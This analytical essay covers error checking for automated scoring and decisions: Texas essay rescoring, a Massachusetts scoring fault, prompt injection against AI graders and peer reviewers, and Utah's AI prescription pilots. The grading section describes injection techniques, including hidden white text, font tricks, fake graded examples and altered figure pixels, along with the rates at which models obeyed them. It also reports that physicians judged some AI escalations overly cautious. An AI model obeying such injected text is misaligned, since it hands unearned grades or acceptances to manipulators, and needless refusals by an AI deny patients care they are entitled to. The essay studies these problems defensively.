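CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports a bill of more than $170,000. This is consistent with the $50 fee for each unchanged test, which comes to $171,750 for 3,435 tests. Arlington paid about $184 for each score that rose.

### Why these shares are not error rates

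Districts submit essays for rescoring when they expect the scores to rise. Arlington's superintendent, Matt Smith, told CBS News Texas that many of the district's students were "in a marginal range". Suppose, as a made-up example, that a second reader would raise the scores of 10,000 out of 100,000 essays and lower another 10,000. Teachers submit 2,000 essays whose scores look too low, and none of the 10,000 that were scored too high. The second reader raises 600 of the scores. The district reports that 30 percent of the submitted scores were wrong, although only 10 percent of all essays were scored too low.

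The state's preferred figure, that fewer than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading responses changed, is misleading in the opposite direction. In the example, 10 percent of the 100,000 essays were scored too low, but only 600, or 0.6 percent, were corrected, because nobody looked at most of the essays. Only the random sample can give the rate for all essays.

As the number of requests tripled, the share that led to a change fell from 28 to about 21 percent, which is also consistent with districts submitting their strongest cases first. In addition, the state had begun to rescore many borderline essays automatically, which removed some of the best candidates for a request.

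An agency official wrote to a superintendent in 2025 that changed scores reflect "the inherent variability in evaluating writing" and not automation itself. The 2026 figures lend this some support. KSAT reports that people had given the original mark for 42 percent of the scores that rose, well above their share of all marking in 2024. Routing may be one reason, because it gives people the essays on which readers disagree most. A proper comparison would require counting the submitted essays that people had marked first.

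A Texas court accepted a similar argument in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the test. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which was right. This is fair for a one-point difference but much less convincing for some of the third-grade results from Dallas, where scores rose on 85 percent of about 450 tests, and nearly 40 percent of cases rose by at least 4 points out of 10. When two marks are four points apart, at least one is seriously wrong. Selection can explain why there were so many of these errors, because a district that searches for bad errors will find them even if they are rare.

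Younger students' scores also rose more often in two other districts. In early results from Arlington, scores rose on 25 percent of submitted tests from grades 3 to 8, compared with 16 percent from high school. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that in Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, near San Antonio, the score changed on 133 of 452 tests from the lower grades but only 11 of 145 high-school tests. Districts may have selected tests differently by grade, but a pattern across three districts is a good reason for the state to examine the youngest students' tests in its random sample.

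A better test would mix disputed essays with undisputed ones that had received the same score, and give them to readers who did not know which were which. The readers would have to be free to lower scores as well as raise them. If they raised scores equally often in both groups, the state could learn little about individual essays from the districts' complaints.

Review on request also depends on who asks. A principal in Dallas doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a rescore. North East, another district in the San Antonio area, submitted no tests after deciding that rescoring would not improve its scores or ratings. Neighbouring Northside used a model to choose which schools' tests to submit, and sent 60 tests from one school. Three of them reached a higher level.

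### Automatic review near a cut-off

The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that in December 2025 the state began automatically rescoring essays, at no charge, if a student's total was within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, will require automatic rescoring by human scorers from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

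Confidence-based routing selects marks that are likely to be wrong, while the new rule selects marks where a small error would matter. Using both helps because the engine may be one point off even when its confidence is high, and one point rarely matters in the middle of a band. The rule also helps students whose district would not have paid for rescoring. Officials in Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescoring together improved the ratings of five schools in 2026.

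The workload can be large. Northside told KSAT that the process affected 23 percent of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. If that means people reread those essays, and the same share applied to the 2.3 million essays in these grades in 2024, readers would have had about 500,000 more to mark.

The rule applies only to students just below a level, so it can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 students are one point below the line and 1,000 have just reached it, and that a second reader would move 20 percent of each group across the line. Rereading only the first group raises 200 students and lowers none, so the pass rate rises even if the engine had no bias. Texas may reasonably prefer this, because failing a student by mistake does more harm than passing one by mistake. A company that reviewed only refusals would see its payments rise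 too, and could easily mistake the increase for proof that its agent had been too strict.

Districts have adapted quickly. One told reporters it now submits students two points away, because the state already covers those one point away.

### The essays that Massachusetts missed

In 2025, the Massachusetts engine gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's test, the MCAS. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that in mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not fit the students' essays. A district official, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, marked three of them again. Two scores were off by one and two points, and she gave a six to the third essay, which had received zero out of seven. The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the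 state says the issue was resolved in early August.

According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the engine gives the first score in grades 3 to 8 and trained readers check 10 percent of essays, while in grade 10 a person also scores every essay. Readers should therefore have already seen well over a hundred of the 1,400 faulty essays. A random 10 percent would be 140, and chance would rarely move that number below 118 or above 162. Any faulty essays from grade 10 would raise it.

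State officials blamed a "temporary technical issue" and did not explain why the rereading had missed it. One possible reason is that the affected essays were too few to stand out from ordinary disagreements. If, for illustration, a reader and the engine normally differ on 40 percent of essays, 75,000 rereadings would produce about 30,000 differences, and chance alone would typically vary that total by about 134. Of the 140 affected essays, 56 would have shown a difference anyway, so the fault would add only 84, too few to detect from the overall agreement rate.

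Daily figures might have revealed the fault. If marking was spread evenly over 30 days and the whole fault fell on one of them, readers would normally have found about 1,000 differences that day, give or take 24. An extra 84 would be more than three times the usual variation. A list of the largest differences would be simpler still, because an engine's zero next to a reader's six should prompt someone to open the essay that day, whatever the average.

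The readers may also have compared their marks with correct scores, and the fault may have arisen later, for instance when software transferred the scores to the students' records. In that case, rereading the essays would not have helped. The remedy would be the same kind of read-back that a flight cancellation needs, with the sample drawn from the scores that families will see.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10 percent of essays may not be enough for such high-stakes results. But doubling the sample would have raised the expected number of faulty essays in it from 140 to 280, and the first 140 had not led anyone to raise an alarm. The state would probably gain more from a rule about what happens when a reader's score and the engine's differ widely.

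The preliminary release worked as a check because it gave teachers time to object before families received full reports. But a check that depends on complaints is unlikely to reveal marks that are too high.

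## Scores for submissions that contain instructions to the AI grader

A language model used as a grader is open to prompt injection because it receives the teacher's instructions and the student's work in the same text. The teacher writes the rubric in ordinary language, and software inserts the student's answer, commonly in the middle. The model then has to work out which sentences are instructions from the teacher and which are part of the answer. Texas's state scoring engine cannot follow instructions, so if a student filled an essay with orders to award full marks, the engine would score them like any other text.

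The student gains from a higher score and controls much of what the AI grader reads, and there is no separate record of what score the work deserves. The same instructions to the grader can also work on many questions, so the student doesn't need to know the rubric or see the exam in advance.

The best-documented case is academic peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Acceptance is the benefit, and it can greatly affect a career. Many reviewers now use language models for help. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8 percent of reviews for one large machine-learning conference in 2024 were AI-assisted.

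### Papers addressed to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Readers can't see white text on a white background, but software that extracts the text passes it to the model. The Decoder reports that most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI.

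*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts 18 such manuscripts by the instructions they contained. Ten had instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, including the strengths to praise. Outlines are probably the hardest to detect from the finished review, because it contains reasons as well as a verdict.

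Waseda's defence fails for all 18. An author who only wanted to expose an AI reviewer could have asked for a harmless code word.

### Rules and traps at the conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) draws the same distinction in its *Publication Ethics*, which treats a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if the author meant it to win a favourable review from a language model, but allows hidden prompts that detect AI use. ICML had banned its 2025 reviewers from using language models to write reviews, and it compares authors who sought favourable reviews this way to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML learned of the problem only after it had chosen the papers. It then found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and let them stand because the conference was about a week away.

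Another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), classified hidden instructions as misconduct for 2026. ICLR also requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output.

In 2026 ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke its ban on language models. The ban applied to some reviewers, while others could use models to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference's organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain how they enforced it. For each paper they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contains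 both is strong evidence that a model wrote at least part of it.

The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. A person checked each review in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a probability of 0.0001 that even one of the reviews under the ban was falsely flagged. They admit that the trap is easy to avoid and may catch only the most careless users.

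Shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. Leading models thus still readily acted on text in a document they were supposed to assess. However, the instruction was only to add a phrase, which is harmless, and a model that does so might still refuse to raise a score.

The conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid prompts in papers in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text, blamed the authors and rejected their paper. He reversed his decision after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who did not report it did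 not receive this instruction. Any organisation that plants markers in people's work needs to tell its reviewers how to recognise them, to prevent wrongful refusals.

The conferences have also officially tried AI reviewing, without letting a model set the score. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so a hidden instruction could distort the comments but not directly change a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 a paper. NeurIPS offered AI feedback to authors in 2026 but did not show it to reviewers or the people who decide on papers.

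### How far a hidden instruction moves a score

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *"Important" You should give me full credits!*, had five AI models grade student answers with and without added text. They used 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 real student answers to each. The added text was written by hand, refined by another model, or made up of many fake examples in which answers of any quality received full marks. On average, the score rose in 56.9 percent of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, raised every score in response to the handwritten text, by an average of 40 to 83 percent of the scale depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer than 10 percent of scores in response to the first two kinds of text but was much more vulnerable to the fake examples.

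The success rate counts any rise, however small, and a model may score the same answer slightly differently the second time. The size of the gain is therefore more informative. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a smaller test on 100 ninth-grade essays, in which one blunt instruction raised GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

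Models differed just as much in peer review. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, gave 12 models 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. With the instruction added, Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of about three quarters of the papers it had first scored below 8 out of 10, and roughly two thirds reached 8 or more. GPT-5.4 raised the scores of 9.5 percent, and fewer than 2 percent reached 8 or more. An organisation that switches to a cheaper model can therefore lose most of its protection against such instructions, even if its rubric stays the same.

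Warning a model about hidden instructions gives only limited protection. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) had four models recommend whether to accept 180 medical manuscripts. The researchers then inserted hidden text with instructions to give the opposite recommendation. The models reversed their recommendations in 84.4 percent of cases without a warning, and in 76.8 percent when the review prompt included an instruction to disregard such text.

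These averages mostly measure sabotage, though. The models had initially accepted nearly 90 percent of the manuscripts, so most of the hidden text asked for rejection. Only 77 of the 720 cases tested whether hidden text could win an undeserved acceptance. It succeeded in 58 of those (75 percent) without the warning and 31 (40 percent) with it. The warning may therefore work better against wrongful grants than against attacks overall, although this comparison rests on only 77 cases and four models from 2025 or earlier. The experiment also had no control group in which a model reviewed the same unaltered manuscript twice, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

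The warning also included an instruction to report any hidden recommendation. Claude Opus 4 reported one in 98.8 percent of manuscripts, yet its recommendation changed in 38.9 percent. DeepSeek-V3 reported one in 61.1 percent and changed its recommendation in all but one case. Software that processes the grader's output should read these reports as well as the recommendation. Whenever the grader reports text addressed to it, the software should discard the score and send the submission to a person.

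### Finding the instruction before grading

The most direct check for hidden text compares what a person can see with the text the model receives. Software converts each page to an image, runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it, and compares the result with the text stored in the file. White text appears in the file but not in the OCR result.

Li, Xiong and colleagues altered a font so that the page displayed an ordinary copyright notice while the file contained an instruction. A search for white text alone would miss this, but comparing the displayed text with the text in the file would catch it. The comparison also raises false alarms when the software misreads a formula or a table, and some files contain invisible text for good reasons, such as descriptions of images for blind readers. A person should therefore look at the flagged passage before anyone accuses the author.

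Grading only the recognised text removes most hidden instructions without having to identify them, but it doesn't help against an instruction in plain view, such as small print on page 30, or one inside a figure. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) also raised scores by changing the pixels of figures in ways people would not notice. The largest rise was a combined 14.11 points across eight scores, each out of 10. This attack needed access to the model's internal workings, which few authors would have.

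Another approach is to have a second program look for text that resembles an instruction. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested several detectors, and the next table shows the share of manipulated answers that the best two caught.

| Added text | PIGuard | OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 94% | 96% |
| Refined by another model | 88% | 6.5% |
| Many fake graded examples | 78% | 3% |

OSS-Guard was slightly better on the familiar kind and almost useless on the other two, so a company that tested only on well-known wording would have chosen the wrong detector. With PIGuard, the fake examples raised 15 to 23 percent of scores, depending on the grading model, compared with 40 to 84 percent when the grader had only a warning. The PIGuard figures assume that every flagged answer gets the score it would have had without the added text, which in practice requires someone to remove the text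 or grade the answer by hand.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. For handwritten text, PIGuard's published results imply that it wrongly flags about 0.4 percent of honest answers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 students add instructions to the grader. The detector would catch 94 of them and also flag about 400 honest students, so roughly four out of five flags would be wrong. Human reviewers could manage that number of answers, but an automatic zero for every flag would wrongly give zeros to about 400 honest students.

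Zhao, Khan and colleagues propose splitting a paper into short passages and comparing each with a library of known attacks, because one malicious paragraph is easy to miss in a long document. They report no false alarms. But this method also depends on what is in the library, so an author may evade it by writing a new attack.

The position of a warning seems to matter. On one small model, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text by 54.5 percent, compared with 28 to 32 percent for warnings placed after the answer. With the earlier warning, the model has the rule to treat everything that follows as data before it reaches the injected instruction. The warnings hardly changed the scores of honest answers, so there is little reason to leave them out.

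### Testing whether the score is deserved

Companies often require a model's output to follow a fixed format, or schema, such as a whole number from 1 to 10 in a field called "score". Software rejects any other output, which prevents a score of 12 out of 10 and stops stray text from reaching the next program. This check doesn't catch a wrong score within the allowed range, such as an 8 that should have been a 3. All 12 models in the peer-review experiment had to answer in a fixed format, and their scores still rose.

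A schema is more useful if the grader only reports whether the work meets each point of the rubric, and ordinary software adds up the marks. A demand for the top score then has to distort many small judgements, each of which is easier to check. Passing only these findings to a second model may also help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers and found that one was only mildly affected by injected text. This may be because its final stage never received that text. But the final stage still depends on the earlier findings and will combine them even if they are false.

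Grading twice with different models and escalating large disagreements works best when one of the models doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, would often have disagreed on the manipulated papers. If both models follow the instruction, they agree on a wrong score. Even for honest work, agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores but only 0.15 between AI and human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

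The two graders also need a common scale. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared five AI reviewers on 120 papers that human reviewers had given an average of 4.8. With the standard instructions, the most generous model averaged 7.7 and the least generous 5.2. If a system paired those two models and escalated any gap above 2 points, it would send most papers to a person. It would also miss a hidden instruction that raised the stricter model's score by 2.5 points, since the scores would then match. Software should subtract each model's usual offset before comparing scores, and recalculate it after any change to the grading instructions, because stricter instructions cut the most generous model's average by more than a point in the same study.

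Comparing AI scores with human scores causes even more escalations. In tests by a team led by the University of Cambridge, three AI systems gave more than 750 student essays the same degree class as human examiners only 35 to 65 percent of the time. Escalating every mismatch would require rereading at least a third of the essays, though nearly all of them would contain no instructions to the grader.

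A more precise comparison has the same model grade two versions of the submission, one with all the text in the file and one with only the text visible on the page. The rubric and the model's tendencies are the same in both runs, so a large difference in scores suggests that the hidden text affected the grade. The software should also grade some honest submissions this way to measure how much scores normally vary between runs.

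Another check requires the grader to quote the passage that earns each mark. A program can then catch invented quotations by searching for them in the work. A manipulated grader can still quote real sentences in support of an inflated score, so someone has to read the quotations and judge whether they deserve the marks. This is much quicker than reading the whole work.

The grader's comments can reveal a manipulated score. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in versions of a medical paper and gave them to three older models. Hidden text raised the share of recommendations to accept from zero to nearly 100 percent, even when a model had found the flaws. A program could flag any review that lists a serious flaw and still recommends acceptance. But the hidden text also made the models worse at finding flaws. They caught every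 planted flaw in the methods section 25.6 percent of the time, down from 56.3 percent, so many manipulated reviews would contain no contradiction to flag.

Some authors may be able to raise their scores without hidden instructions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes "paper laundering", in which a language model rewrites a paper in response to an AI review and the score rises although the science is the same. Searching for hidden text will not detect this because the paper contains none.

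Planted cases test the whole system, whatever the cause of an error. The organisation takes work that people have already scored, adds a known manipulation to some copies or rewrites them cosmetically, and checks whether the scores change. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes tests of this kind before launch, with specially written papers, repeated runs and adversarial inputs. Biswas and colleagues also inserted 783 errors into published papers. The full system found 64 percent of them, while a single request to the same kind of model found 43 percent. Because the researchers knew which errors they had inserted, they could measure how many the full system missed.

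The organisation needs to repeat these tests, like test payments, after every change to the model or the rubric. It can also use ICML's trap by hiding a request for a random phrase in a test paper. This shows at once whether the grader acts on text in the work, without anyone needing to know what score the paper deserves. A grader that passes may still fail against wording no one has thought of yet.

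### When a person sees the AI's score first

Many organisations would respond by leaving the final decision to a person, which helps only if that person would notice a wrong score. In an experiment published in June 2026, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested 1,339 teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals. Each teacher graded a piece of student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, which the researchers labelled as coming from either an AI system or a colleague.

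In the harsh version, work that deserved 8 out of 10 came with a score of 5. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that teachers corrected this score less when they thought it came from AI, and that the remaining unfairness was 22 percent larger. In the lenient version, work that deserved a 2 also came with a 5. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* reports that labeling the score as AI-generated made no measurable difference in this version.

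So an AI label seems to protect wrongful refusals from correction more than wrongful grants. But this doesn't mean that teachers reliably correct generous scores. Every teacher saw a wrong score, so the experiment measured the effect of the label, not the effect of seeing a score. People tend to stay close to the first number they see (anchoring), and this can happen with a colleague's number too. To measure the full effect, a third group would have to grade the work without a suggested score.

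Reviewers' own reports are a poor substitute for measuring how much an AI review influences them. In AAAI's survey, only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. But people often don't notice when an anchor has influenced them, the survey was voluntary, and AAAI had left out scores, which would have been the most obvious anchor.

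The survey does give some support to using AI as a second opinion. Of the same respondents, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to find, while 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated GPT-5.2's reviews at least equal to the best human reviewer's on nearly half the papers. Its criticisms were more often significant but less often correct, so someone has to check each one against the paper.

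Reviewers can preserve most of this benefit by scoring the submission before they see the AI's comments, as the blind readers in Texas do. The AI's score stays hidden. If a reviewer then changes the score, the software keeps both versions and the reason. When the AI has praised a paper that the reviewer marked down, the reviewer has reason to look for an injection. ICLR used a similar order in 2025. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of more than 20,000 ICLR reviews, in which the AI tool commented on reviews only after reviewers had submitted them.

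This order saves little reading time, because the person still has to read the work itself and not just the AI's summary.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 to compare reviews written without AI, with free use of a language model, and with guided use. It randomly assigns reviewers to these conditions for each paper, and senior reviewers judge the results without knowing the condition. This should show whether AI help improves reviews of ordinary papers. The organisers could learn whether reviewers would catch a manipulated score only if they also included some papers with a score they knew to be wrong.

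## Prescriptions and medical coverage: reviewing approvals and reviewing refusals

In most of the earlier cases, a wrongful grant benefited the person who received it, but a wrong prescription can harm the patient, so approvals need medical review as well as fraud controls. Utah has been testing AI systems that issue prescriptions since January 2026. Doctors there check every approval at first, and fewer once a system has a good record. For medical coverage, where an insurer or public program decides whether to pay for care, the rules usually let software approve a request but require a qualified person to make any refusal.

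### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health, a startup based in New York, began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the process. Patients scan their face with an app and fill in their medical history. The software rates the severity of the acne and chooses a treatment, taking the patient's history into account. Each prescription then goes to a pharmacy under a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. Utah waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber under a program that lets companies test AI products that state rules would otherwise block.

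The AI can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must also turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state calls these rules hard stops, but they are only as reliable as the information they use. The pregnancy rule may depend on what the patient reports, and the severity rule on a score the AI assigns.

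In the first stage, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Nolla can apply to move to the next stage if physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI misses no hard stops. The AI then sends prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, week by week. In the last stage, a physician checks only a monthly sample of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

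The table compares these stages with those for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions.

| Review by physicians | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients (since changed) |
| Every case, after issue | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| A sample, after issue | At least 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

### Renewing existing prescriptions

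Doctronic's pilot started in January 2026. Its AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change the dose or start a new medicine. The list of about 190 drugs excluded controlled substances but included blood thinners, antidepressants and heart medicines, so a wrong renewal could seriously harm a patient.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the checks. An outside service verifies the patient's identity, which stops one person from opening several accounts to collect extra refills. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. Next, Doctronic looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription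 with a different dose. This lookup matters most for security, because a forged label cannot change those records. Finally, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and wanted more information about the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious. This means that out of every 100 requests, physicians agreed with about 66 renewals, wanted more information about six, and considered about nine of the 28 escalations unnecessary.

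The state also reported, more favourably, that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. But a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this figure could not have been lower than 91 percent. Nobody reported how many of the accepted renewals a second physician would have questioned. In the remaining 3 percent of cases, both physicians wanted more information. If each had objected to a random 9 percent of cases, both would have objected to less than 1 percent. Some of the approvals that both questioned therefore probably lacked something important, unless the second physician was influenced by knowing that the first had objected.

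After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The company's analyses rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

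Doctors' organisations objected, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep refilling a prescription without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it provides little evidence of how safe the AI would be without the physician.

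The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. Ordinary practice is also an imperfect standard. Doctronic's proposal to the state notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

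*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

### What a record without errors can show

Suppose that physicians review n independent cases and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is wrong once in 200 cases will often get through 100 without a mistake. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

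(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed, no errors | Upper bound on error rate | Possible errors in 100,000 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |

The bound is the error rate above which a review that found no errors would have been unlikely. The actual rate may be much lower. The same rule applies to the Texas essays that got an automatic zero. If people read 300 of them and found every zero correct, they could rule out an error rate above about 1 percent, but there could still be up to about 3,200 wrong zeros among 320,000.

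One error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one error in 500 cases gives an upper bound of 0.95 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Nolla can pass its first stage with more disagreements than that. If physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10 percent. Many disagreements are matters of judgement rather than errors, but the test is still loose. An AI that agreed with physicians only 90 percent of the time in the long run would have about a 6 percent chance of passing.

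The state's description refers to agreement across "hundreds of cases", which would give a tighter bound than the 100 patients in the first stage. Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The company puts its agreement with doctors in internal tests at over 96 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If both figures refer to the same tests, the system could have disagreed with doctors in up to about 400 cases. To judge safety, an outsider would need to know how many of those disagreements would have harmed someone.

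For hard stops, n is the number of patients who should have triggered one. Suppose that eight of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have severe acne (an invented figure). Even if the AI stops all eight, the upper bound on the share it misses is 31 percent, using the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for small samples. Waiting for enough pregnant patients to apply would be slow and risky. The company can instead submit several hundred invented cases that should each trigger a hard stop, including some with contradictory answers.

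A pooled total has the same weakness. Doctronic's original 250 cases, spread over about 190 drugs, averaged little more than one per drug. Even five error-free renewals of a blood thinner would leave an upper bound of 45 percent on that drug's error rate. The state has since fixed much of this by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions and receive state approval before moving to the next stage. The heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital are no longer on the list.

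The amount of review in the second stage is also unclear. Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent. If physicians found no errors, reviewing all 1,000 would put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the error rate, while reviewing 100 would put it at only 3 percent.

### Why the true error rate may be higher

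The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70 percent and miss the rest at random, the upper bound on the error rate after 500 cases rises from 0.6 percent to about 0.86 percent. But misses are rarely that random, and a kind of error that reviewers never recognise can be common even when they have found no errors at all. The next section covers how often reviewers miss errors.

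Physicians reviewing AI prescription renewals in Utah are most likely to miss information the AI failed to collect. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the AI does not ask about a new supplement, the reviewer may see no sign of a possible interaction. A better audit would include telephone interviews with some patients by a clinician who has not read the AI's notes.

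Reviewers also need to be independent of the company. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results of its first five months. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will oversee the expanded program. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the prescription reviews.

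The cases may not be independent either. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI assesses a patient's kidney disease incorrectly, it may make the same mistake on all three prescriptions. Even when the assessment is right, the three successes are partly the same success counted three times. The agreement counted patients, but the new rule counts prescriptions. Counting each patient once per group of medicines would be safer.

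The bound applies only to patients like those already reviewed, and later patients may differ. People who join a pilot in its first weeks may be younger or healthier than those who arrive after an advertising campaign. Dishonest users are an extreme example, because reviewing five hundred honest patients reveals almost nothing about how the AI will treat someone who has learned which answers lead to approval. The company needs to test that with deliberate attacks.

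An update can also make the record obsolete. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget reports. For example, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously.

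The escalations that physicians judged unnecessary make up about 9 percent of all requests. If the AI approved all of them, its approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 percent, and roughly one approval in nine would be of a kind it used to send to a doctor. But loosening the threshold may also let through some of the 19 percent of requests that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate. The clean record of the earlier approvals does not include requests of either kind.

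### When to return to full review

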